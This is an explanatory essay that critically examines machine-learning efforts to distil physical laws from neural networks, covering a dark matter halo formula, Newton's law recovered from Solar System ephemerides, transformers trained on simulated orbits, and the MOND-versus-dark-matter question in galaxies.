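| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On the visible halos, the network's error was about a fifth lower than the formula's. On the hidden ones, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by 10%. Averaged over all halos, the network's error was still slightly lower, at 0.079 against 0.083, because the hidden halos are only a fifth of the total. The formula would have the lower average error if they made up more than about a quarter.

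Leaving out the dense halos barely changed the fitted constants. C₁ and C₇ shifted the most, by about 5%, and the cutoff distance moved by less than 1%. The formula fitted to the remaining halos is thus almost the same as the one fitted to all of them, so it is no surprise that it also worked on the dense halos.

One published error is inconsistent with the others. A formula fitted to all the halos should do at least as well across them as the same formula fitted to 80% of them. Yet the paper gives an error of 0.0882 for the formula fitted to all the halos and figures that average to 0.083 for the one fitted to 80%. The researchers may have minimized a different kind of error in the fit, or measured the two errors on different sets of halos. The gap is two-thirds as large as the rise in the formula's error from 0.0811 to 0.0892, so the exact size of that rise means little. The rise in the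 network's error to 0.142 is much too large to be explained this way.

The paper does not report how δ is distributed among the hidden halos, so it is also unclear how far outside the training range the test went. The average δ of these halos can be at most about 2.5, because otherwise they alone would push the error of the best constant prediction above 0.421. The wrong formula for F-2 in the previous section passed a test at twice its training range but would have failed badly at five times. Errors for separate bands of δ, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, would have shown whether the dark matter formula becomes less accurate in denser regions.

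### Why the network may have failed

Part of the rise in the network's error may come from overfitting rather than poor extrapolation. The error of 0.0634 was measured on the halos used to train the network. The network has roughly 600,000 weights, and there were only about 173,000 visible halos, so it may have fitted some of their chance features. The researchers could have measured this by keeping back a random sample of halos with δ below 1 from training. The paper reports no such error, so the comparison can't separate the two.

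Hiding halos based on their δ also distorts the training data near the cut. Suppose that halos with a certain arrangement of neighbours have a typical δ of 1.1, with a scatter of 0.1, roughly what the formula's average error implies. Only about one in six of these halos falls below 1 and stays in the training data, and those that remain have a typical δ of about 0.96. For arrangements with a typical δ of 1.2, the remaining halos have a typical δ of about 0.97. A flexible model trained on such data will learn a relationship in which δ levels off just below 1. The ReLU network then extrapolates in a straight line from this flattened edge and underestimates the dense halos.

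The formula can't level off in this way. For a halo of given mass it is a straight line in e_i, and its constants are fitted to all the visible halos at once, most of which lie well below the cut. This rigidity keeps it from levelling off whether or not it is the true law. The hand-designed formula is equally rigid, so it shouldn't level off either. If this explanation is correct, most of the network's errors on the hidden halos were underestimates. The paper gives only the sizes of the errors, not their signs, so readers can't check this.

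The dense halos also differed less from the training data than the name of the test suggests. A halo with a high δ mostly has more or heavier neighbours inside the same sphere. The calculation for each neighbour is similar to those in the training data, and only the total goes beyond them. The network was designed to add up the contributions, so the search did not have to discover that step.

### Comparisons the paper does not make

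The paper's best evidence that the formula's form is more than an accident is that a second search found it again without the densest fifth of the halos. The form therefore does not depend on those halos. But the first search had also used the remaining 80% of the data, and both searches used the same network design, function library and selection rule. The second search would probably have found the formula again even if it were only a convenient approximation to the mass in a sphere. A search on a different simulation would have been a stronger test.

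The comparison also doesn't isolate what the network contributed, because the network helped to find only the formula's form, and the constants were fitted directly to the halos. For the reduced data, the supplement gives constants only for the distilled formula. It gives no error on the hidden halos for the hand-designed formula, the formula based on velocities, or the distilled formula with the constants that the search had fitted to the network.

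The hand-designed formula would have been the most informative of these. If its error had also stayed nearly constant, the better extrapolation would be a general property of short formulas that add up nearby mass, and would be little evidence for the particular formula Eureqa found. If its error had risen sharply, that would have given some support to the additional terms in the distilled formula.

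Cranmer and colleagues also did not run a search without a network on the halos. Their one run of Eureqa without a network used six simulated bodies. In the published peer reviews of their paper, one reviewer found the generalization test exciting but asked for a baseline from earlier methods, while another admitted to lacking the expertise to judge the new formula. The summary of the reviews also asked for a comparison with symbolic regression alone. A direct search on the halos could have been quite simple, with only two input variables, the halo's own mass and the total mass within 20 units.

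A third reviewer wondered whether the graph network could be built with addition, subtraction and powers from the start, as equation learners are. This would test whether the formula's advantage comes from the functions it uses.

The experiment used one simulation at one moment and made one cut in δ, though more data were available. According to *Predicting Interloper Fraction with Graph Neural Networks*, Quijote stores halos at five different times, and 2,000 of its simulations vary cosmological parameters such as the amount of matter. The distilled formula contains neither time nor any of these parameters, so its constants must include their effects. It would be a harder test to check whether the formula's form holds in a younger or emptier universe, with the same constants or new ones, than to check whether it holds in denser parts of the universe it was fitted to.

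### "A new law"

Cranmer and colleagues present a new analytic formula in their abstract, but in their conclusion they claim to have discovered "a new law for cosmological dark matter". In the published version of the paper, they also call it "profound" that a formula generalizes better than the network it was distilled from, though they ask for follow-up studies to understand why. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that in this simulation a short formula based on the mass near a halo predicts δ to within about 0.09 and continues to do so in regions denser than those used to fit it.

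Cranmer and colleagues open their paper with a quotation from Wigner's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960) and recall the essay after this result. Wigner also asked whether our physical theories are unique. He considered the suspicion that a physicist settles on a familiar mathematical relation "simply because he does not know of any other similar connection". Similarly, a search program may settle on a formula because its function library lacks the alternatives.

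Wigner gave examples of formulas that turned out far more accurate than the data behind them. Newton could check his law of gravity to about 4%, and it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent. The early rules of quantum mechanics came from problems such as the hydrogen atom and had no meaning for helium, yet the theory built on them gave the energy of helium to one part in ten million.

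The dark matter formula has no success of this kind. Its error was slightly larger on the hidden halos than on the visible ones, though both were the same sort of object in the same simulation. Such precision can't be expected here, because the catalogue leaves out much of the matter, so even a perfect formula would have some error. But that also makes it harder to tell a true formula from a good approximation.

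Wigner listed theories that gave accurate results but were false, among them Ptolemy's epicycles, Bohr's early model of the atom and the free-electron theory of metals. Shortly before the lines that Cranmer and colleagues quote, he concluded that the accuracy of our theories "may not prove their truth and consistency".

No later work seems to have tested the dark matter formula on another simulation or on observations. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) used the same method on halos, but distilled different formulas from a graph network, for estimating how much matter a simulated universe contains. It tested those formulas on simulations run with other programs.

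## Newton's law recovered from planetary orbits

Nobody knew the right formula for the dark matter around a halo, so nobody could check the one the search returned. Planetary orbits allow that check because their law is known. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey, Cranmer and colleagues, 2022) applied much of the same method to the Solar System and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The formula also predicted the planets' orbits more accurately than the network it came from. The new difficulties were that the forces differ by many orders of magnitude and that training had to find the masses of the bodies along with the forces.

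### A network with Newton's mechanics built in

The data came from Horizons, a NASA service that gives the positions and velocities of Solar System bodies at any chosen time. The researchers used 31 bodies with masses of at least 10¹⁸ kilograms: the Sun, the eight planets and 22 moons. They took one snapshot every 30 minutes from January 1980 to January 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and validated it on the last three. The network learned to predict each body's acceleration, which the researchers calculated from changes in the body's velocity.

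The graph connects every body to every other, which gives 465 pairs. For each pair, a small network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number per body, and returns a three-component vector. The rest of the model treats this vector as a force, applying it to one body and its opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides the sum by that body's number to get an acceleration. This is Newton's second law, F = ma, with the adjustable number in place of the mass.

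Newton's third law allows these numbers to be interpreted as masses. If two bodies exert equal and opposite forces of size F on each other, their accelerations are F/m₁ and F/m₂, and the ratio of the accelerations is m₂/m₁ whatever F is. Without this constraint, the small network could compensate for a wrong mass by changing the force. Multiplying every mass and every force by the same factor still does not change the accelerations, so the researchers fixed the Sun's number at 1.

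The choice of variables helped as well. Distances between the bodies run from roughly 100,000 kilometres to six billion. The network therefore received the logarithm of the distance, the logarithms of the masses and the direction as angles, and it produced the strength of the force through an exponential. In these variables, Newton's law is a plain sum:

log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r.

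A network can easily learn a power law like Newton's, whatever the exponent. A force that falls off exponentially would have been harder to learn.

At every training step, the program also rotated the whole system in a random direction. The planets move nearly in one plane, and Uranus and Neptune complete only part of an orbit in 30 years. Without the rotations, the network could have learned forces that depend on direction in space.

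### From the network to the inverse-square law

PySR then searched for a formula that matched the output of the small network. It worked from 500 examples, each of them a random pair of bodies at a random moment that the network had not trained on. The inputs were the two learned masses, the three components of the displacement and the distance r. The function library contained only +, −, × and ÷. Out of more than one hundred million candidates, the one with the highest score was

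F_x = −G m₁m₂x / r³,

where x is one component of the displacement and G is a fitted constant. The other two components gave similar results. Together they make an attractive force of size Gm₁m₂/r² along the line between the bodies, which is Newton's law, and the fitted G was very close to the true value.

The inputs and the library made this formula easy to reach. The distance r is the square root of x² + y² + z², and the four arithmetic operations cannot produce a square root. Without r among the inputs, the search could not have returned Newton's law exactly. With r supplied, the law needs only seven symbols and six operations, a complexity of 13. The library can express a force that falls as 1/r² or 1/r³, or sums and ratios of such terms, but not one that falls as 1/r^2.1. The search therefore couldn't test whether the exponent is exactly 2 or only close to it.

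Most of the rivals were weak. Only two of the formulas whose orbits the paper plots contain the masses, and a formula without masses is unlikely to predict orbits well in a system where the Sun is a thousand times heavier than Jupiter. A formula of complexity 17 gave orbits that overlapped perfectly with those of the formula of complexity 13, so the choice between these two depended on the preference for short formulas.

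### What happened to the masses

The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, over all bodies and ten training runs from different random starts. The researchers then replaced the small network with the formula and retrained the masses and G, and the average error fell to 1.6%. The model stores masses as logarithms, and the paper does not say whether its percentages refer to the masses or to their logarithms. If they refer to the logarithms, a 1.6% error for a body with a ten-billionth of the Sun's mass would mean an error of about 45% in the mass.

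The errors in mass were largest for bodies that hardly pull on anything else. In Newton's law, a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it affects only the motion of its neighbours. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and small moons such as Hyperion and Nereid barely disturb anything. The correlation between a body's influence on the others and the error in its mass was −0.64 with the network and −0.87 with the formula, which suggests that the remaining errors came mostly from the data's lack of information about light bodies.

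The fitted masses are evidence for the formula that does not depend on predicting orbits. A wrong force law would probably have pushed them away from their known values to compensate for its errors. In a previously unstudied system, however, we would have no known masses to compare with.

### Rollout error and extrapolation error

On the three validation years, the network's squared relative error in predicting accelerations was about 0.2%, so its typical error was the square root of that, about 4.5%. In rollouts, the network's orbits agreed with the data at first but began to drift after several months. The formula's orbits were more accurate over time, even with the masses that the network had learned. With the refitted masses, they were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

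Lemos and colleagues attribute the drift to small errors that grow quickly because the equations for many bodies are strongly non-linear. For a planet, even a small, steady error is enough to cause drift. If a model overestimates the Sun's pull by 1%, a planet that starts with the right position and speed will follow an orbit about 1% smaller, with a period about 2% shorter. It will gain about 7° on the real planet every orbit, so after three years the model's Earth would be about 22° ahead.

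This is rollout error, and it can become large even if every input stays within the training range. Extrapolation error occurs only on inputs outside that range, and it can occur in a single step. A long rollout can also cause extrapolation error, for example when a moon drifts to a distance from its planet that was absent from the training data. The researchers added random noise to the training inputs to make the network more robust to such drift.

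The inner planets and the moons mostly repeated orbits from the training years, so the validation years contained few unfamiliar inputs. Uranus and Neptune moved into new parts of their orbits, but their distances from the Sun changed little, and the random rotations had already covered the new directions. The network's failure was therefore mostly accumulated error within its training range. Comparing the single-step errors of the formula and the network on the same snapshots would have shown this directly, but the paper reports that error only for the network.

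The researchers also used the validation years to decide when to stop a training run, which they did after 20 passes through the data without improvement on those years, and to decide which runs to restart because they did badly. This may have made the network look slightly better than it was, so it does not explain why the formula did better.

That advantage is still evidence about the formula. In the dark matter study, the constants came directly from the halos. Here the formula's form, constant and masses all came from the network, yet it predicted better than the network. This is probably because the network's errors vary with distance and a formula with a single constant can't reproduce that variation, so much of the error averages out. The formula can improve on the network this way only if its form is nearly right over the distances in the data. A rollout is also a demanding test within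 that range, because small steady errors that would go unnoticed in a single step build up over many steps.

The researchers could have used the same data to test extrapolation by training on the bodies out to Saturn and then predicting the acceleration of Neptune, which is about three times as far from the Sun as Saturn is. In the earlier simulations, Cranmer and colleagues had at least tested their networks on more bodies than they trained on.

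### The claim about any scale

The paper claims that the formula "should generalize to any scale" because it is correct, while the network is accurate only for inputs like its training data. It also claims that the formula can model the dynamics of galaxies and the network cannot. The researchers tested neither claim. The largest distances in their data are about six billion kilometres, and the centre of the Milky Way is about 40 million times that distance from Earth.

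In the dark matter study, good extrapolation counted as a sign that the formula was true. Here, readers expect the formula to extrapolate because they already believe it is true, given three centuries of other evidence for Newton's law. Someone who had only these 33 years of orbits would not have that reason to expect it, and at the scale of galaxies Newton's law does not predict the observed motions from the visible matter alone.

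The network would fail at large distances, partly because of its activation function. With tanh units, its predicted force would stop falling with distance far outside the data. The researchers avoided ReLU because ReLU units can get stuck at zero during training. If a ReLU network had trained successfully, it would have extrapolated in a straight line, which in these logarithmic variables is a power law, quite possibly with an exponent close to 2.

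### Orbits that come from a calculation

The positions in Horizons are calculated, although Lemos and colleagues describe their data as real and noisy observations. *The Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE430 and DE431* (Folkner, Williams and colleagues, 2014) explains how the Jet Propulsion Laboratory produces its tables of planetary positions, called ephemerides. A program computes the orbits from equations of motion that include the pull of 343 asteroids, and researchers adjust its parameters until the orbits fit radar, laser and spacecraft measurements. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer version produced by the same procedure. The tables in DE431 run to the year 17,191, so they include positions that nobody has yet observed.

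The orbits still match the real Solar System closely, and Folkner and colleagues put their uncertainty below a kilometre for the inner planets. But the orbits were computed from equations that already contain Newton's law, with small corrections, and the same equations were used for 1980 to 2010 and for 2010 to 2013. The experiment shows that the method can find a law in smooth, very accurate orbits that obey it closely. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on raw measurements, which have gaps and errors.

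### What the method assumed

Much of Newton's theory was in place before training began. The table lists the main assumptions and where each one enters.

| Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up | The network sums one vector per pair |
| Acceleration is force divided by a constant for each body | The network divides the sum by the learned mass |
| Forces are equal and opposite | One vector serves both bodies, with its sign reversed |
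| Only relative positions matter | The inputs are displacements |
| No direction in space is special | Random rotations during training |
| Forces do not depend on speed | The small network receives no velocities |
| Power laws are easy to represent | Logarithms of distances and masses |
| The law is a short formula in the masses, the displacement and r | The inputs, library and selection rule of the search |

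The remaining task was to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance. That relationship is the substance of the law of gravitation, but finding it is a much smaller problem than finding a theory of motion from a table of positions.

Lemos and colleagues write that no theory can be discovered without some constraints or assumptions, and that recovering the law was "only possible through the use of inductive biases", particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also say that the logarithms and the spherical coordinates made the learning easier. They see the formulas that a search returns as a short list of candidates for scientists to test by further experiment.

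### Mercury's perihelion

Even a formula with the right form may not be exact. If the Sun alone pulled on Mercury and Newton's law held exactly, Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, would stay in the same place. Park, in *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft*, reports that it advances by 575.31 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Genova, Mazarico and colleagues (2018), in *Solar system expansion and strong equivalence principle*, attribute about 532 arcseconds to the pull of the other planets, which Newton's law accounts for. Another 43 come from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and Newton's law does not explain them.

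Over the three validation years, the unexplained part is 1.3 arcseconds. At Mercury's closest distance to the Sun, this is a shift of about 290 kilometres, which the planet covers in about five seconds. The orbit data are accurate enough to include this shift, but the experiment could not have found it, because relativity changes the force on Mercury by roughly one part in ten million and the network's typical error of 4.5% is several hundred thousand times larger.

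The relativistic equations of planetary motion multiply Newton's law by a factor that starts with 1 and continues with terms such as GM/(rc²) and v²/c², where v is a speed and c is the speed of light. They also add terms that depend on velocities or accelerations. Newton's law is thus the correct leading term, and the corrections are tiny in the Solar System. Even a better network of the same design could not have learned the full equations, because its inputs don't include velocities.

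Better accuracy alone would not have shown that the formula had the right form either. If the force fell as 1/r^(2+δ), a planet's perihelion would advance by an angle of about πδ on every orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so a δ of 0.00000016 would account for the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's law leaves unexplained. But the same δ would make the Earth's perihelion advance by about 10 arcseconds per century, where relativity predicts about 4. A formula fitted to Mercury alone could therefore match its orbit and still have the wrong form, and the error would show up only when the formula was tested on another planet.

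A model with no formula can also come close on Mercury. Zhong, Miller and Maggioni (2021), in *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides*, fitted the force between each pair of bodies as a flexible curve that depends only on distance. They used daily positions of the Sun, the eight planets and the Moon from the same kind of ephemerides, training on the 450 years from 1500 and testing on the next 50. The curves have about 8,500 adjustable numbers, while Newton's law needs only the masses.

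The curves reproduced the bodies' positions better than Newton's law did, including in the test years. They gave an advance of 567 arcseconds per century for Mercury's perihelion, while Zhong and colleagues measured 577 from the data and Newton's law gave 533. The relativistic equations gave 569 in the same calculation, so the calculation may be off by several arcseconds. For Mars, Newton's law matched the data slightly better than the curves did.

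The curves depend only on distance, so they cannot contain relativity's velocity terms. But on a given orbit, a planet's speed is nearly fixed by its distance from the Sun, so a curve fitted to that orbit can account for part of their effect. A spacecraft passing at the same distance with a different speed would need a different correction. Each curve also covers only the distances that its pair of bodies reached during training, so the model that predicted later years better than Newton's law gives no information about the force at other distances.

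## A transformer that predicts orbits but yields no single law

Lemos and colleagues built much of Newton's mechanics into their network before training it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits without building in those mechanics. They then searched its output for a law of gravity. The transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but symbolic regression returned a different formula for each new sample of its output, and none was Newton's law.

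### Predicting positions

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. They ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every planet follows an ellipse around its star. Each system became a sequence of x and y positions, spaced a week apart in half the systems and six months apart in the rest. The positions lie between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), and the researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins. The transformer, which has 109 million weights, learned to predict the next position's bins from the earlier positions, much as a language model predicts the next word.

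The transformer's predictions for systems it had not trained on had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions. But planets move little between observations, so a rule that simply repeats the last position would score about 0.998, by the paper's own error figures. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

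### Five samples, five formulas

To look for a law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a new task with far fewer examples. They began with the Solar System, where they gave the network the true force on each planet at 1% of the points and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were poor.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each and two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They kept the 5,000 test-system moments that most resembled the training data in masses, positions and velocities. PySR searched for a formula that matched the network's predictions at 1,000 of these moments, given the true planet mass m₁, star mass m₂ and distance r. It could use +, ×, sine, cosine, the exponential and the reciprocal, with a maximum complexity of 20, while Newton's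 law needs about 10.

The researchers repeated the search on five samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies. The formulas give the force up to a constant factor.

| Sample | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these contains all three variables, and only two contain the distance. Apart from its oscillating first factor, the formula for sample 1 gives a force that grows with distance and shrinks as the star gets heavier, the reverse of Newton's law. The formula for sample 2 is nearly constant if the search received masses in units of the Sun's mass, since no planet exceeds a thousandth of that. In the same units, 1/m₁ ranges from a thousand to ten million, so the formulas for samples 3 and 4 oscillate thousands of times as m₁ changes.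 Vafa and colleagues list the formulas without saying how well each one fits.

They also ran a control to check that the search could have succeeded. For each test point, a simple reference model found the two training points with the most similar masses, positions and velocities and averaged their true forces. The same search on this model's predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples.

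### A check that needs no outside data

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample". But according to their appendix, all five samples are random draws from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. That network is a single fixed function, so it can't apply one law to one draw and another to the next. More likely, no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes its output, and each search fitted chance features of its 1,000 points. The network receives positions, not these three variables, so its errors may depend on things the search couldn't express, such as an orbit's orientation.

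Either way, the disagreement is a warning sign that can be found without new data. In the equation-learner experiments, only a test outside the training range exposed the wrong formulas. Here the researchers chose test points close to the training data, and the formulas still disagreed. Someone distilling a formula in an unfamiliar field could run the same check by drawing several samples of the network's output, searching for a formula in each and comparing the results. The comparison should cover the formulas' predictions as well as their form, since two formulas that look different can be algebraically equal. It would also help to repeat the search on a single sample, because evolutionary search is partly random.

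Agreement between samples is much weaker evidence. A search whose library lacks cosine could return the same polynomial for every sample of cosine data, and that polynomial would still fail outside the range of the data. The repeated search on the dark matter halos had the same weakness, since it used the same library as the first search.

### Why good prediction did not require the law

A planet on a circular orbit shows how a network can predict positions without any law of gravity. If the planet turns through an angle θ between observations, its x coordinate obeys

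x(next) = 2 cos θ · x(now) − x(previous),

and y obeys the same rule. Three past positions are enough to work out cos θ, and the rule then predicts the rest of the orbit without a force or a mass. Newton's law would add the connection between orbits, namely how θ depends on the star's mass and the distance. A network that receives a long stretch of each orbit can read θ off the data and rarely needs that connection.

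Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They trained a network to predict moves and then fine-tuned it to output the board. The board it produced was often wrong, but the legal next moves on it frequently matched those on the true board, so the network had kept the information needed to predict moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) report experiments on orbits that support this account. They trained transformers on simulated ellipses, varied how many past positions the network could use, and tested which quantities a linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers) could recover. With 100 past positions, the probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost exactly, with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the result reversed, and the R² for the force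 reached 0.999. The networks with long histories also made better long-range predictions, so choosing between these networks by accuracy would have favored the one that encoded the force less precisely.

### What the planetary study had built in

The transformer had far more data than the graph network of Lemos and colleagues, but far less help.

| | Lemos and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
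| Data | 31 bodies in one solar system | 10 million simulated systems |
| Positions | Displacements between bodies | Bins, with no built-in notion of which bins are neighbours |
| Masses | One adjustable number per body | No separate place for them in the network |
| Forces | One vector per pair, equal and opposite | None until fine-tuning |
| What the search fitted | A force inside the network, learned without force labels | Predictions of a network fine-tuned on true forces |
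| Function library | +, −, ×, ÷ | +, ×, sine, cosine, exponential, reciprocal |

Vafa and colleagues draw this contrast themselves and call built-in physical assumptions a promising way to improve such models. The assumptions also made distillation feasible, because Lemos and colleagues knew which part of their network computed a force. The transformer had no such part to extract.

The operator libraries explain some of the difference in how the formulas look. If the search on the transformer's output had been limited to arithmetic, it could not have produced nested sines. It would probably still have missed Newton's law, since the control indicates that the problem lay in the predictions. But it would have returned tidy ratios of masses and distances, which a reader could more easily mistake for physics.

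### Was force a fair test?

The force task has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. The pull on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but, as with the light bodies in the planetary study, the orbits contain almost no information about that mass. Planet masses in the dataset vary by a factor of 10,000. The two labelled forces from each test system supply the missing scale, but the network could use them only by storing a separate scale for every system in its weights. The reference model was given the planet's mass, which made its problem much easier.

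Another difficulty is that the force varies by a factor of about two billion over the sampled masses and distances. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error of the force itself, so a few very strong forces would outweigh all the others.

An experiment in the appendix mostly avoids the problem with the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, viewed from their centre of mass. Both bodies then move visibly, so both masses can be inferred from their orbits. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/exp(r). This is still wrong, but it is closer than the five formulas above because it rises with one of the masses and falls with distance. Missing information may therefore partly explain why those five formulas are so strange.

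Besides testing force, the researchers used an inductive bias probe. Unlike the linear probe above, it tests how a network generalises from only a few examples. They made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of a system's masses, relative position and relative velocity, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. If the transformer generalised using those quantities, systems with similar values should have received similar predictions from each copy. Often they did not, and very different systems received similar predictions. The transformer also did poorly on the pairs of similar mass, even when the test points came from orbits that the fine-tuning had partly covered.

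### Does fine-tuning erase what the network learned?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment but kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning altered the later layers most, and speed and distance became harder to read from them.

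This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information the network had before, but weaker evidence that the network contained Newton's law. Over a short interval, a planet's acceleration is nearly proportional to its next position minus twice its current position plus its previous position, so any network that predicts the next position accurately has most of what it needs to compute acceleration. The force could also be read fairly well from the long-history networks of Liu and colleagues, although those networks encoded the ellipse more precisely. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that a probe can't distinguish a quantity that a network uses from one that is merely readable.

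Internò and colleagues also say that the fine-tuning data were too narrow because every system had a star of the same mass. That is true of the Solar System test, but the 9,000 systems used to produce the five formulas had stars between half and five times the Sun's mass.

Their distillation is less conclusive than their correlation. The best formula from the frozen network is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, which they count as recovering the inverse-square law. A simpler candidate from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), grows with distance, and another consists of three nested sines. None of the three includes the planet's mass. They list candidates from only one search, so it is unknown whether the 1/r² term would reappear in other samples.

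### Changing the network

Liu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the bins. The network starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours, and has to learn their order from data. In the transformer that Vafa's group released, a linear readout of the stored numbers for each bin recovered its coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. Such imprecise coordinates would make distances hard to compute, though the network must hold accurate positions in some form, because it predicts them so well.

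To fix this, they used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs and restricted the network to two past positions. The restriction builds in the Newtonian principle that a planet's position and velocity determine its motion. The central mass was also the same in every orbit, so the force depended on position alone. They did not distil a formula, and they note that a probe works only if the researcher already knows what to look for.

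*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins and changed the training instead. It fine-tuned several transformers on 25 known forces per orbit and measured how well the predicted force arrows lined up with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. A plain transformer scored 0.337. The best version, which predicted positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective linking each body's successive positions, scored 0.544. Both scores are low, given that the arrow only has to point at the star, which requires no law of gravity. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in learning geometry from binned positions and a few labels. The version that forecast orbits most accurately was again not the one that learned forces best, although each force result comes from a single pretraining run.

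### Language models on the same problem

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues gave a similar task to three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated systems, the prompt listed a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, and the models had to supply the missing forces. Vafa and colleagues told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin but called the forces only "outcomes".

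The masses do not change within a system, so the outcome multiplied by r² is constant, and one known outcome is enough to calculate the others. In the paper's sample prompt, this product differs by only 0.05% between the two outcomes shown, about as much as rounding the coordinates would cause. Most of the predictions were still poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it had for the transformer. The researchers say this may be because there were fewer systems. The models date from 2025 and each had to write out hundreds of values, so the test is weak evidence about what newer models, or models with a calculator, would do.

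## Gravity in galaxies: when the data do not fix the formula outside their range

Lemos and colleagues claimed that the formula they recovered from planetary orbits could also model the dynamics of galaxies. That is a long extrapolation in acceleration. Neptune has the smallest acceleration of the Sun's planets, about 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared (m/s²). Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies accelerate at around 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², about 66,000 times less. At such low accelerations, Newton's law applied to the visible matter alone predicts the wrong motions.

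### Two ways to repair Newton's law

Far outside most of a galaxy's visible mass M, Newton's law gives V²/r = GM/r² for gas moving at speed V on a circular orbit of radius r. The speed should therefore fall as 1/√r, as it does for the planets in the solar system. In spiral galaxies it stays roughly constant instead.

One repair keeps Newton's law and adds unseen mass, the dark matter halos of the earlier section. The other keeps the visible mass and changes the law at low accelerations. Mordehai Milgrom proposed this in 1983 as modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND). If g_bar is the acceleration that Newton's law gives for the visible matter, and g_obs is the actual acceleration, MOND sets

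g_obs = ν(g_bar/a₀) × g_bar,

where a₀ is a new constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s². The function ν is 1 when g_bar is much larger than a₀, which gives back Newton's law. When g_bar is much smaller, g_obs becomes √(a₀ g_bar). Inserting V²/r and GM/r² then gives V²/r = √(a₀GM)/r. The radius cancels, leaving V⁴ = a₀GM, a speed that doesn't change with distance.

MOND fixes ν only at these two extremes. In between, researchers choose a function that fits, such as the "simple" form ν(x) = ½ + √(¼ + 1/x) or the exponential form ν(x) = 1/(1 − exp(−√x)). For Neptune, x is about 55,000. The simple form raises Neptune's acceleration by about one part in 55,000, and the exponential form raises it by far too little to measure. Even the larger change is about 2,500 times smaller than the typical error of the network that Lemos and colleagues trained, so their method would almost certainly have returned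 Newton's law in a universe that obeyed MOND.

If dark matter is the right explanation, the formula based on planetary motion still holds in galaxies, but it predicts motions correctly only when the unseen mass is included. If MOND is right, the formula itself fails there.

### How the two repairs stand

Most astronomers favour dark matter. Da Silva (2026), in *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration*, notes that the cosmic microwave background (light left over from the early universe), the growth of cosmic structure and the bending of light by galaxy clusters mostly weigh against modified gravity. But nobody has detected a dark matter particle. *For modified gravity, it's the LITTLE THINGS that matter* (2026) lists this as dark matter's most serious difficulty.

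MOND does best inside galaxies. It predicted that V⁴ would be proportional to visible mass, and when astronomers first measured that relation in 2000, they found a power between 3.5 and 4 with little scatter (Desmond 2025, *Modified Newtonian Dynamics*). MOND does worse in galaxy clusters, where it leaves some of the mass unexplained. In the Bullet Cluster, a pair of colliding clusters, the mass follows the galaxies rather than the much heavier gas.

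The Solar System is a problem too. In most versions of MOND, the Milky Way's gravity should slightly distort Saturn's orbit. Measurements from the Cassini spacecraft put the distortion at 3 ± 3, in units of 10⁻²⁷ per second squared, while the usual MOND models predict about 35. A ν that switches abruptly to Newton's law would remove the conflict, but fitting the galaxies requires a gradual change. Desmond puts the disagreement at about nine standard deviations.

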